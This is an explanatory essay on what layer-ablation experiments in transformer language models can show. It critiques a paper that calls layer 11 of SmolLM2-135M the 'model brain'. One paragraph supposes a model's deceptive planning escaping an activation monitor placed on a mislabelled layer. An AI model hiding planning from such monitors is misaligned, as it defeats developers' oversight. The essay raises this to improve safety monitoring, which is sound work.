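# Functional labels for transformer layers: what ablation results can and cannot show

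## Transformer layers, ablation and functional labels

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Most of a transformer is a stack of layers that share one design and differ only in their weights, the numbers learned in training. Nobody assigns a layer a job beforehand. To find out what a layer contributes, researchers often disable or damage it, measure how much worse the model then predicts text, and name the layer after the job they suppose it has. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) applies this method to SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers and 135 million weights. It numbers the layers from 0 and labels layers 1 and 2 the "input parser" and layer 11 the "model brain".

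Names like these are functional labels because they ascribe a function to a layer. A function here is what a component contributes to some capacity of the whole system, and we should be able to describe it as an operation on particular information. "Input parser" comes fairly close, since parsing means working out the structure of a text. "Model brain" is much vaguer, because it suggests that the important thinking happens in layer 11 without naming any operation that the layer performs.

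### From token to prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token in its vocabulary has a number. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's starting vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is 576 in SmolLM2-135M. The model also needs information about word order. The simplest designs add a second vector that encodes the token's position, while others handle relative position inside the layers.

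The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and it is the only place where information moves from one token's position to another's. The feed-forward part, a small two-step network, works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in, so that the whole layer amounts to

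$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector entering layer *l* and $f_l(x_l)$ is everything that the layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to it. (Strictly, $f_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, through attention.) The running vector is known as the residual stream. Writing the equation out for all *L* layers gives

$$x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(x_{L-1})$$

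The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus one contribution from every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers communicate. All later layers can read what a layer writes there, unless a layer in between deletes it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These are the model's predictions for the next token.

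### Why a model can survive the loss of a layer

Setting the output of transformer layer *l* to zero turns the equation into $x_{l+1} = x_l$. The next layer can still process this vector because it has the same length as before, and it still contains all earlier contributions. Without the added $x_l$, each layer would pass on only its own output, so setting that output to zero would cut off everything before it.

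A toy example with two linear layers shows the redundancy. Because the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects in a linear layer, the output is $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x))$, which has four paths from input to output. Removing the first layer leaves $x + f_2(x)$, or half of the paths. Real layers are not linear and cannot be separated this exactly, but Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use a similar decomposition to explain why a transformer can be viewed as a collection of shallower networks working in parallel.

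In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. They report that the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted, which was catastrophic. They suspect that residual connections contribute to this robustness by letting training build many partly independent paths.

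*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model. Skipping a layer or swapping two neighbours did fairly little harm to performance, except in the first and last few layers. The paper compares the middle layers to a line of painters, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on unchanged. The middle layers are not interchangeable, though. When Sun and colleagues gave a run of them the weights of the centre layer, performance fell much faster than when they skipped those layers. The middle layers seem to share a format for information but process it differently.

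Even if a model still works after a layer is ablated, every later layer receives an input that lacks the ablated layer's contribution, so what each later layer adds may also change. The total damage combines the loss of that contribution with the effects of the loss on later layers.

### Loss, nats and perplexity

Researchers usually measure how much damage an intervention does with next-token loss. The loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats. The mean loss on a text is the average over all positions.

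Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, and lower is better. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports a perplexity of 16.44 for GPT-2 Large on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Its mean loss was therefore ln(16.44), or 2.80 nats per token. This perplexity corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 16 equally likely tokens. An intervention that doubled the perplexity to 32.88 would raise the mean loss by 0.69 nats, to 3.49.

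The same conversion works for any ratio. A tenfold rise in perplexity adds 2.30 nats to the loss and a hundredfold rise adds 4.61, whatever the starting point. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, moderately large differences in loss become enormous when a paper reports damage as a percentage increase in perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000, so a higher figure means that the model is doing worse than guessing uniformly at random.

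Perplexity also depends on how it is measured. The same Hugging Face page gives 19.44 for the same model and text when the evaluation cuts the text into separate chunks, which leaves many tokens with little context before them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) add, in the chapter on large language models in *Speech and Language Processing*, that comparisons between models with different tokenizers are hard to interpret because the score is an average per token. This problem does not affect comparisons between a model and its ablated copy, which share a tokenizer. A more serious limit for ablation studies is that perplexity measures only how well a model predicts a given text. Accuracy at answering questions, translating or reasoning has to be tested separately.

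### Ablation, probing and patching

Ablation means removing a component's normal contribution and observing what changes. The component may be a whole layer, its attention part, its feed-forward part or something smaller. Researchers use several forms:

- Skipping passes the residual stream around the layer, as if the layer were not there.
- Zeroing sets a component's output to zero; for a whole layer this is the same as skipping, while for one part of a layer the other part still runs.
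- Mean replacement puts in the component's average output over many inputs.
- Replacement from another input puts in the output that the component produced on a different text.
- Noise adds random disturbance to the component's output, or to the input from which the model computes it.
- Altering the weights leaves the layer running but changes the calculation it performs, for instance by giving it the average of its two neighbours' weights, as Wietrzykowski did.

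In the first five forms, researchers run the model, replace the component's output with another vector, and compare the model's predictions before and after. Ferrando and colleagues set out this scheme formally. The forms differ in where the replacement vector comes from, which affects what the resulting damage measures. A layer's ablation sensitivity is therefore always how much a chosen score worsens under a stated form of ablation on stated data, and a layer has no single ablation score.

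Researchers use two other methods to look for something more specific than damage. One is probing, which means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations, the vectors the model computes as it runs. For example, one might collect activations for sentences with positive and negative sentiment, train the probe on some of them and test whether it can classify the rest.

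Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measuring the change in output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model given "Rome is in" would answer "Italy". When the researcher takes the output of one feed-forward part from a run on "Paris is in" and inserts it at the same place in the "Rome is in" run, the answer becomes "France". The operation is the same as ablation by replacement from another input, but it is more informative because the two texts are chosen to differ in one known respect. The researcher can therefore check whether the answer changes in the predicted direction instead of merely getting worse.

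### Four claims inside one label

Calling layer 1 of a model its "input parser" could mean at least four things, which are easy to confuse.

It could mean that the model is sensitive to the layer, so that damaging layer 1 in a certain way worsens the score on a certain text. An ablation experiment measures this directly. It could also mean that some task depends on the layer, for example that the model can no longer work out which noun is the subject of a sentence when layer 1 is removed and everything else is unchanged. Supporting that claim requires testing the task itself, and a rise in average perplexity is not enough.

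The label could also mean that the activations at layer 1 contain certain information, such as which word-pieces belong to the same word. A successful probe is evidence for this. Finally, the label could mean that the layer performs an operation, such as combining separate word-pieces into a representation of the whole word. Only this last claim is about what the layer does, and it is how a reader will naturally understand the word "parser".

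In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) directly investigate a specific operation, detokenization, in which a model combines word-pieces into representations of whole words. Using activation patching on paired inputs, they traced it in Llama2-7B to a two-stage process at Layer 1. They specify the input, the output and where the change happens. Evidence could show them to be wrong on any of these points, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could do the same for the label "model brain".

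One of the four claims can be true while another is false. Because information stays in the residual stream, a probe at layer 11 may succeed by reading something that layer 3 wrote and layer 11 never used or changed. High sensitivity can also have causes other than the job in the label. Lad and colleagues note that removing the first layer throws the rest of the network "off distribution", meaning that it receives activations unlike those it received in training. A collapse under those conditions shows that later layers depend on the first one, but a parser is only one possible cause of that dependence. Yet in their table of proposed processing stages, the observable signature of detokenization is catastrophic sensitivity to deletion and swapping, so the table alone supports the operation only with evidence of sensitivity. Elsewhere in the paper they add other evidence, such as early-layer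 attention falling mostly on nearby tokens, and they call the stages a hypothesis.

### Decisions that rest on labels

Functional labels matter because people use maps of layer function to decide what to do with a model. Some use them for pruning, which means removing layers to make a model smaller and faster. A layer that looks redundant on average may still matter for particular tasks. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work in which pruned models did worse at factual questions and long answers, and retraining did not make up the loss. People can also use the maps to guide training. Wietrzykowski proposes giving each layer a share of the training budget according to its importance and how quickly it recovers from damage, with little or nothing for layers classed as redundant. For both purposes, sensitivity may be a good enough guide even if a label such as "brain" for layer 11 is inaccurate,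 provided that the test data cover what the model will have to do.

To correct a fact in a model by changing a few weights, it helps to know where the model stores that fact. Lad and colleagues cite work that placed knowledge in the feed-forward parts of middle layers, and follow-up studies suggesting that facts can be spread across layers. Someone who trusts the label "fact storage" for one layer could change that layer and leave the same fact in place elsewhere.

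Safety monitoring probably depends most on correctly identifying the operation a layer performs. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering transformers would help to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Suppose a developer monitors the activations of a layer for signs of deceptive planning, and the layer was labelled "core reasoning" because damaging it sharply raised perplexity. If the planning takes place in other layers, or is spread over many, the monitor could miss it, and the developer would have little reason to suspect a problem.

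## How layer 11 of SmolLM2-135M came to be called the "model brain"

Wietrzykowski's ranking of the layers in SmolLM2-135M starts from one of several tests of the model. Wietrzykowski replaced the weights of one layer at a time with the average of the weights in the two neighbouring layers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Layer 11, for example, ran with the average of layers 10 and 12. Wietrzykowski then measured perplexity on ten sentences, which was 22.60 for the intact model. A layer's importance is the percentage by which replacing its weights raised perplexity.

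Four rows are enough to show how labels and scores go together. The last two columns follow from the published percentages and the baseline.

| Layer | Label | Reported rise in perplexity | Resulting perplexity | Added loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | redundant | 0.0% | 22.60 | 0 |
| 1 | input parser | +2,737% | about 641 | 3.35 |
| 11 | model brain | +63,419% | about 14,400 | 6.45 |
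| 29 | redundant | 0.0% | 22.60 | 0 |

The paper then uses these results to give the layers anatomical labels. It calls layers 8 to 11 a "cortical core" responsible for deep reasoning, and layer 11 the brain because it is the most fragile and the slowest to recover from damage. It labels layers 23, 24, 27 and 28 output processors and compares them to the motor cortex. Most of the others are labeled "connective tissue". Layers 14 and 17 are labeled "anti-layers" that supposedly make the model worse, like a vestigial appendix.

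None of the experiments included a reasoning or parsing task. To connect layer 11 with reasoning, one would at least need to show that damaging it affects problems that require reasoning differently from problems that do not.

It is also doubtful that this model does much deep reasoning. Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M* model card reports a score of 1.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, with five worked examples in the prompt. The model gets 51.3 percent on Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50 percent. On ARC, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, it gets 43.9 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. The model can therefore do better than guessing on some tasks, but these scores give little support for calling any part of it "the seat of deep reasoning".

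### The damage in nats

A rise of *r* percent in perplexity is equivalent to an increase of ln(1 + *r*/100) nats in the mean loss. The increase is ln(635.19), or 6.45 nats, for layer 11 and ln(28.37), or 3.35 nats, for layer 1. The percentages make layer 11 look 23 times as important as layer 1, although the increase in loss is only about twice as large.

Both figures describe the same results correctly, but a fixed baseline makes them easier to interpret. The obvious one is uniform guessing, where perplexity equals the vocabulary size.

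We can work out that size from the number of weights. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) gives the dimensions of SmolLM2-135M and a total of 134,515,008 parameters. Subtracting all the other parameters leaves 28,311,552 for the embedding matrix, which the model uses at both the input and the output. Each token takes up 576 of these, so the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. Uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 49,152, or a loss of 10.80 nats.

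The intact model has a loss of 3.12 nats on the ten sentences, 7.68 nats lower than uniform guessing would give. Replacing layer 1 removes 44 percent of that advantage, and replacing layer 11 removes 84 percent, leaving only 1.23 nats. A predictor that did not use the context could also beat uniform guessing by giving more probability to common tokens such as "the" and the comma.

A model in that state will probably fail at nearly everything, including parsing, recalling facts, spelling and reasoning. The result therefore cannot show which of these layer 11 normally contributes to, if it contributes to any of them in particular. Some of the damage may also arise in the 18 layers after it, which now receive input unlike what they received in training. A milder intervention would be more informative, such as moving layer 11's weights only a small part of the way towards the average and checking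 which abilities decline first.

### Averaging is not removal

Wietrzykowski replaced layer 11 with a layer whose weights were the average of two sets of weights, so the 63,419 percent figure does not measure the effect of removing layer 11. The replacement wrote something into the residual stream that no layer had written there in training. How much harm this does depends on what the averaged weights compute, and there is a general reason to expect that they compute nothing useful.

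The feed-forward part of a layer has a middle step with many hidden units. Each unit has weights that determine what it responds to and weights that determine what it adds to the output. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) shows that if we reorder the units and move both sets of weights with them, the feed-forward part computes exactly the same function. There is therefore no reason to expect training to put similar units in the same position in different layers. For example, unit 200 in layer 10 may be unrelated to unit 200 in layer 12.

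A small example shows how averaging two layers in such a case can destroy the function they share. Suppose a feed-forward part has one input *x* and two hidden units, which pass on positive values and turn negative values into zero. The first unit multiplies its input by 1 and its output by 1. The second multiplies its input by −1 and its output by −1. Together they always return *x*. A second layer with the same two units in the opposite order also returns *x*. If we average the weights of the two layers, every weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the new layer always returns 0.

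Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) dealt with this problem in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, where they merged feed-forward parts within one model to save memory. They ran sample data through the model, found which hidden units in different layers had the most similar activations, and reordered the units to match before averaging. This worked consistently better than averaging without matching in a language model, an image classifier and a translation model. However, they retrained the models briefly after merging, so their results do not measure how much unmatched averaging harms a model that isn't retrained, as in the SmolLM2 experiment.

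Garcia (2026) provides a closer comparison in *No Free Swap*, which tests different ways of replacing layers in GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and a baseline perplexity of 19.19. Skipping layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1 percent, and giving it a copy of layer 4's weights raised perplexity by 6.6 percent. Merging a single pair of neighbouring layers by averaging their weights raised it by 677.1 percent. The corresponding increases in loss were about 0.05, 0.06 and 2.05 nats.

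The merger did so much damage even though layers 4 and 5 were the most interchangeable pair in the model. When Garcia replaced one layer's weights with the other's, the model's predictions shifted by an average of 0.036 nats, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are the same. Replacing both layers with their average shifted the predictions by 1.85 nats, 51 times as much. Garcia concludes that the layers do approximately the same thing with very different weights.

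In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia replaced both layers in a pair with their average, while in SmolLM2, Wietrzykowski kept both neighbours and overwrote the layer between them. The size of the effect may therefore differ. But the comparison makes it quite plausible that much of the damage in SmolLM2 came from the faulty replacement layer and not from the absence of the original. Layer 11's score also partly reflects layers 10 and 12, because they determine what the replacement computes.

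Wietrzykowski does recognise that averaging can do extra damage, but explains it differently. The paper reports a correlation of about −0.50 between "deltas", apparently the changes in weights from one layer to the next. It suggests that each layer partly reverses the direction of the one before, so that averaging neighbours cancels out what they contribute. This would be an interesting discovery about transformers, but a correlation of −0.50 is also what unrelated weights would produce. Suppose that the weights at the same position in three successive layers are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and that they are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The two changes, $w_2 - w_1$ and $w_3 - w_2$, have only $w_2$ in common, and it has opposite signs in them. Their covariance is therefore $-\sigma^2$, and each change has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. This gives

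$$\text{correlation} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

So the reported value fits the simpler explanation that weights at the same position in neighbouring layers are mostly unrelated and their average is mostly meaningless.

One could test how much this matters by skipping each layer of SmolLM2-135M in turn, using the same ten sentences, and comparing the ranking with the published one. Wietrzykowski estimates that all the experiments in the study take about 45 minutes on a free graphics processor, so the test would cost almost nothing.

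### "Redundant" layers and "anti-layers"

Layers 0 and 29 have only one neighbour each, so they have no pair to average. The results table nevertheless lists both with a rise of 0.0 percent and labels them redundant. The zeros look like missing measurements recorded as results.

Another test in the same paper contradicts the label for layer 29. When Wietrzykowski added random noise to that layer's weights, perplexity rose to 1,289. This is an increase in loss of a little over 4 nats, more than the averaging test produced for layer 1, the "input parser". The result shows that changes to layer 29 can affect the model's predictions. It does not prove that layer 29 matters more than layer 1, because noise and averaging are different interventions.

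Results from other models make the label equally doubtful for layer 0. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in the models they studied. Garcia removed layer 0 from GPT-2 Medium and tested it on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 49 percent to zero, while removing layer 5 lowered it to 44.5 percent. Wietrzykowski seems to have had doubts too, since the paper's proposed training plan treats layers 0 and 29 as anomalous and gives them 15 to 20 percent of the full budget.

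The word "redundant" is a poor fit for other layers as well. Wietrzykowski tried five ways of changing weights, and only multiplying them by 0.9 preserved the model's quality. Setting "redundant" layers to zero destroyed it. Wietrzykowski concludes that these layers make corrections that cannot be "replicated or removed", which is close to the opposite of redundant.

Part of the confusion comes from a different test, in which Wietrzykowski damaged a layer with noise and counted the training steps until the model recovered. Layers 3, 5, 6, 12 and 19 needed ten steps or fewer, and the training plan gives them 0 to 5 percent of the full budget. Quick recovery suggests that a layer is easy to retrain when the rest of the model is already trained, but the model may still need what the layer does.

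The stated baseline perplexity of 22.60 does not seem to be the right one for the "anti-layer" results. Perplexity was 19.4 with noise in layer 14 and 18.5 with noise in layer 17. Compared with 22.60, these would be remarkable improvements of 14 and 18 percent.

We can check this because one of the paper's later tables gives both perplexities and percentage changes. Dividing a perplexity by one plus its percentage change (as a fraction) gives the baseline. Most of the entries imply a baseline near 18.08, as do the thresholds Wietrzykowski used to decide whether a layer had recovered. The difference is too large to come from rounding, because a perplexity of 1,289 is about 7,030 percent above 18.08 but only 5,600 percent above 22.60.

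Against a baseline of 18.08, noise in layer 14 made the model 7.3 percent worse, and noise in layer 17 made it 2.3 percent worse. These small effects suggest that the model tolerates noise in both layers well, and they are not evidence that the layers do harm. This is an inference from the published tables, and Wietrzykowski may have an explanation for the two baselines, such as a different set of sentences. The other baseline, 22.60, is exactly 1.25 times 18.08, possibly because a threshold of 25 percent above the baseline was mistaken for the baseline itself.

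The two baselines differ by only 0.22 nats, which hardly matters for layer 11 but determines whether the effect is positive or negative for layers 14 and 17. The training plan depends on that sign, since it gives layers 14 and 17 no budget and recommends pruning or randomising them.

The paper also describes layer 11 as 10⁶ times as important as layer 17. Layer 11's rise in perplexity was 63,419 percent, so layer 17's would have to be about 0.06 percent, from 22.60 to 22.61. Ten sentences are far too few to show that such a small effect is a property of the layer. A denominator close to zero can make any ratio enormous, and the ratio also depends on the unit, since the same two rises would differ by a factor of about 10,000 in nats. If damaging layer 17 improved the model, as the label "anti-layer" implies, the ratio would be negative and would not measure relative importance.

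### Other reasons why one layer might be fragile

Even if a better experiment confirmed that layer 11 is by far the most fragile layer in the model, it would be a mistake to infer that the most important thinking happens there, because removing a much smaller part can also make a model fail. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing a single weight from Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion, destroyed its ability to generate text, though the model's reasoning cannot take place in one weight. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

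Entire layers can be critical for similarly mundane reasons. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each of ten language models, one layer makes the vector of a particular token, usually the first, hundreds of times larger. The residual stream carries this vector through the following layers almost unchanged, and the vector is much the same whatever the text is about. From the next layer on, the first token also receives a very large share of attention, a phenomenon called an attention sink.

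The rest of the model depends on this vector. When Shi and colleagues masked random entries of it in a version of Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 80 to 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The layer that produces the vector would be doing something more like setting a fixed reference point for attention, but anyone who damaged that layer could easily conclude that they had found the model's brain.

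Shi and colleagues did not test SmolLM2, but there is an indirect hint that layer 11 could be of this kind. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* contains a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a small network that learns to reconstruct the layer's activations from a limited number of features. Up to layer 10, the autoencoders account for 93 to 96 percent of the variance in the activations. At layer 11 the share jumps from 94.0 to 98.9 percent, and it stays above 97 percent until layer 19. A few huge and nearly constant values would have this effect, because they would make up most of the variance and be easy to reconstruct.

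This is only a conjecture. Something else could make the activations easier to reconstruct, and the corresponding layer in the ten models was between layers 2 and 7, earlier than layer 11. But the conjecture explains the fragility of layer 11 at least as well as "deep reasoning" does, and measuring the length of the first token's vector before and after layer 11 would settle whether it is correct.

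### What can be said for the labels

Wietrzykowski acknowledges many of the study's limits, including that it examined a single model, that perplexity on ten sentences does not capture all of the model's capabilities, and that layers classified as redundant may be important for other tasks. Wietrzykowski also calls for tests of the anti-layers in other models. One could defend "brain" as a colourful name for the most important layer, like "appendix" and "connective tissue" for other layers.

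I would accept that defence if the paper only used the metaphor, but its conclusion also calls layers 8 to 11 a "critical reasoning core". None of the limitations it lists covers the inference from ablation damage to a role in reasoning.

Recovery from noise also backs up the ranking. Layers that mattered more in the averaging test tended to take longer to recover, and the most important ones recovered slowly or not at all. This supports the idea that layers differ in how precisely their weights have to be set, but it doesn't show what those weights compute.

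The best evidence that the map is useful is an experiment in which Wietrzykowski trained a new model with it. The method, called Growth Transformer Training, first builds the layers that correspond to the critical core and then adds later layers by cloning. Wietrzykowski compared it with ordinary training in a custom model with 9.57 million parameters, using the same number of steps. The validation loss, meaning the loss on text set aside from training, was 0.127 instead of 0.599, and training was 13 percent faster. (The 54 percent saving in the abstract is an estimate from the planned budgets, 2,760 steps instead of 6,000.)

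A 4.7-fold difference in loss is impressive, though both losses are surprisingly low. If they are in nats per token, they correspond to perplexities of 1.14 and 1.82, so the text must have been very easy to predict. We may not see the same gain on ordinary text.

More importantly, the new method differed from ordinary training in several ways at once. It changed which layers got the most training, but it also built the model up in stages and copied layers that had already learned something. Growing a model this way can help even without a map of layer importance. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) describes MIDAS, which repeatedly inserts new layers into the middle of a model. This method speeds up training and improves results on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning.

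To test the map itself, Wietrzykowski would have needed a control model that grew in the same stages, with the same total budget, but with capacity and training schedule shuffled among the layers. If the control did just as well, the gain would come from growth and not from knowing which layers are important, whereas a worse result would have shown that the map was useful for guiding training.

Even then, the names would remain untested, because the training plan depends only on how much damage ablating a layer causes and how quickly the layer recovers. If we renamed the "model brain" the "attention stabiliser" and the "input parser" the "spelling layer", each layer would get the same budget as before and the new model would reach the same loss.

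The data support a narrower claim about sensitivity. On ten sentences, replacing the weights of layer 11 with the average of its neighbours' weights damaged SmolLM2-135M's predictions more than doing the same to any other layer that has two neighbours.

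## What the damage from removing a layer measures

Most ablation studies give each layer a single number, and labels such as "redundant" often rest on it. Writing the number out shows what it depends on. Let $s(x)$ be the intact model's score on a text $x$. Let $s_{l,r}(x)$ be its score when a replacement $r$ takes the place of $f_l(x_l)$, the vector that layer *l* normally adds to the residual stream. For a dataset *D* of *N* texts, the ablation effect is

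$$E(l, r, D, s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in D} s_{l,r}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in D} s(x)$$

If the score is a loss, a positive effect means that the model got worse. With accuracy, damage makes the effect negative.

The choice of *r* matters a great deal. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) replaced the values of a random half of the units in the attention parts of several models, keeping the same units each time and changing only the replacement values.

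| Replacement value | Loss, OPT 1.3B | Loss, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| The unit's most common value | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| The unit's mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Value from a run on random characters | 4.53 | 4.52 |
| Value from a run on random tokens | 4.89 | 4.71 |
| Value from a run on machine-generated text | 4.26 | 5.88 |

In Mistral 7B, the loss rose by 0.46 when each unit took its most common value and by 3.99, nearly nine times as much, when it took a value from generated text. The most harmful replacement also depends on the model; in OPT 1.3B it was random tokens. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zeroing, mean replacement and replacement from another input as points on one scale, where the data determine the dose for each. On that view, an ablation score is one point on a curve, and two studies that ablate the same layer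 may have measured different points.

The measured damage also depends on the test data. Removing layer 14 of OLMo, an openly documented language model, lowered its accuracy by about 41 percent on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1 percent on programming tasks (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*).

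The measured damage also depends on the score used. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few critical weights of OLMo-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. To answer such a question correctly, the model only has to assign the correct option a higher probability than the other three, which it can often do even when it can no longer write a coherent sentence.

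### Three ingredients in one number

Even for a single replacement, dataset and score, the ablation effect mixes three things. Later layers lose whatever the ablated layer contributed. They also receive off-distribution input and may handle it badly for that reason alone. Working against both, later components may change their output in a way that offsets the ablation. As rough bookkeeping:

damage = lost contribution + harm from off-distribution input − compensation

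A rise of 0.3 nats in loss could come from a layer that contributed 0.3 nats and had no backup. It could also come from a layer that contributed 2 nats, if later layers restored 1.7 of them. Or the layer might have contributed nothing useful on this text, and the loss rose because its replacement disrupted everything after it.

One way to estimate the disruption is to disturb the model by the same amount without targeting what the layer computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image model. Its control disturbances match the ablation in size and position but are unrelated to the block's computation. One version keeps the size of every entry and flips signs at random. If such a control does as much harm as the ablation, the block's content can't explain the harm. In this model, compensation by other blocks depended on the missing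 block's content, not just on the disturbance's size. The same controls would be easy to try on SmolLM2-135M.

### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to reduce the disruption that the replacement value adds in an ablation. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current input, from "spoofing", where the replacement inserts false information. Spoofing can lead the model to treat one input as another, or to combine pieces of information that never occurred together in training. They argue that a component's importance is the damage that remains under the best replacement that carries no information about the input, and that any extra damage under a different replacement comes from the replacement.

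Their method, optimal ablation, puts the same constant vector $a^*$ in place of the component's output on every input:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M_a(x)$ is the prediction with the constant *a* in place. The loss therefore measures how far the predictions move, whether or not the intact model's were correct.

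A toy case shows how much the choice of constant can matter. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of inputs and 11 on the other half, the model correctly gives that number as its answer, and the loss is the squared error. Replacing the output with zero gives an average loss of (81 + 121)/2 = 101, while replacing it with 10 gives a loss of 1. Both replacements remove all information about which kind of input the model received, so 100 of the 101 units of loss come from the choice of zero.

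No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than $a^*$. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which gives at least as much loss as $a^*$, so their average does too.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the optimal effect was 11.1 percent of the effect of zeroing, 33.0 percent of that of mean replacement and 17.7 percent of that of replacement from another input. So for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. The components were attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) and feed-forward parts, so the shares might differ for entire layers.

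There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers must search for it separately for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model used for a task, starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. This takes much more compute than setting the output to zero, but the total is still small for a model with 30 layers.

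Optimal ablation isolates the information about the particular input that a component supplies. It doesn't remove compensation, because later components can still respond to the constant that replaces the component's output, and some spoofing may remain if every possible constant is a little misleading. The constant can also preserve whatever the component does identically for every input, which is an advantage when testing a label such as "input parser", since parsing has to depend on the text. Wietrzykowski's averaged layers fall outside the scheme because their output varies with the input and could be misleading in a different way each time.

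### Four activations and one weight

Removing a layer can have a large effect because of values that have almost nothing to do with the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four enormous values in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B (2023). The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The enormous values occur at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

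These massive activations have a counterpart in the weights, the "super weight" that *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* reports in the older Llama-7B. The two papers average accuracy over different tasks, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful.

| Model and intervention | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Four massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
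| The same four set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-7B, intact | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| One super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.14% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.22% |

The second and third rows show that LLaMA2-7B stops working when the four values are set to zero, but that fixing them at their averages makes no difference. Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the values act as biases, constants that later layers depend on. In those layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry the values, as with the oversized first-token vector that Shi and colleagues studied. Zeroing would therefore rank these four values among the most important in the model, while optimal ablation would give them almost no importance.

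Some of these constants seem to come from the super weight. It multiplies an already large value and adds the product to the residual stream, and setting it to zero shrinks the resulting activation by 75 percent. The published coordinates of super weights and massive activations also match. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations are in entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector, and the model's one listed super weight writes to entry 2533 in the layer where the massive activations first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, the shared entry is 4743, again in the same layer.

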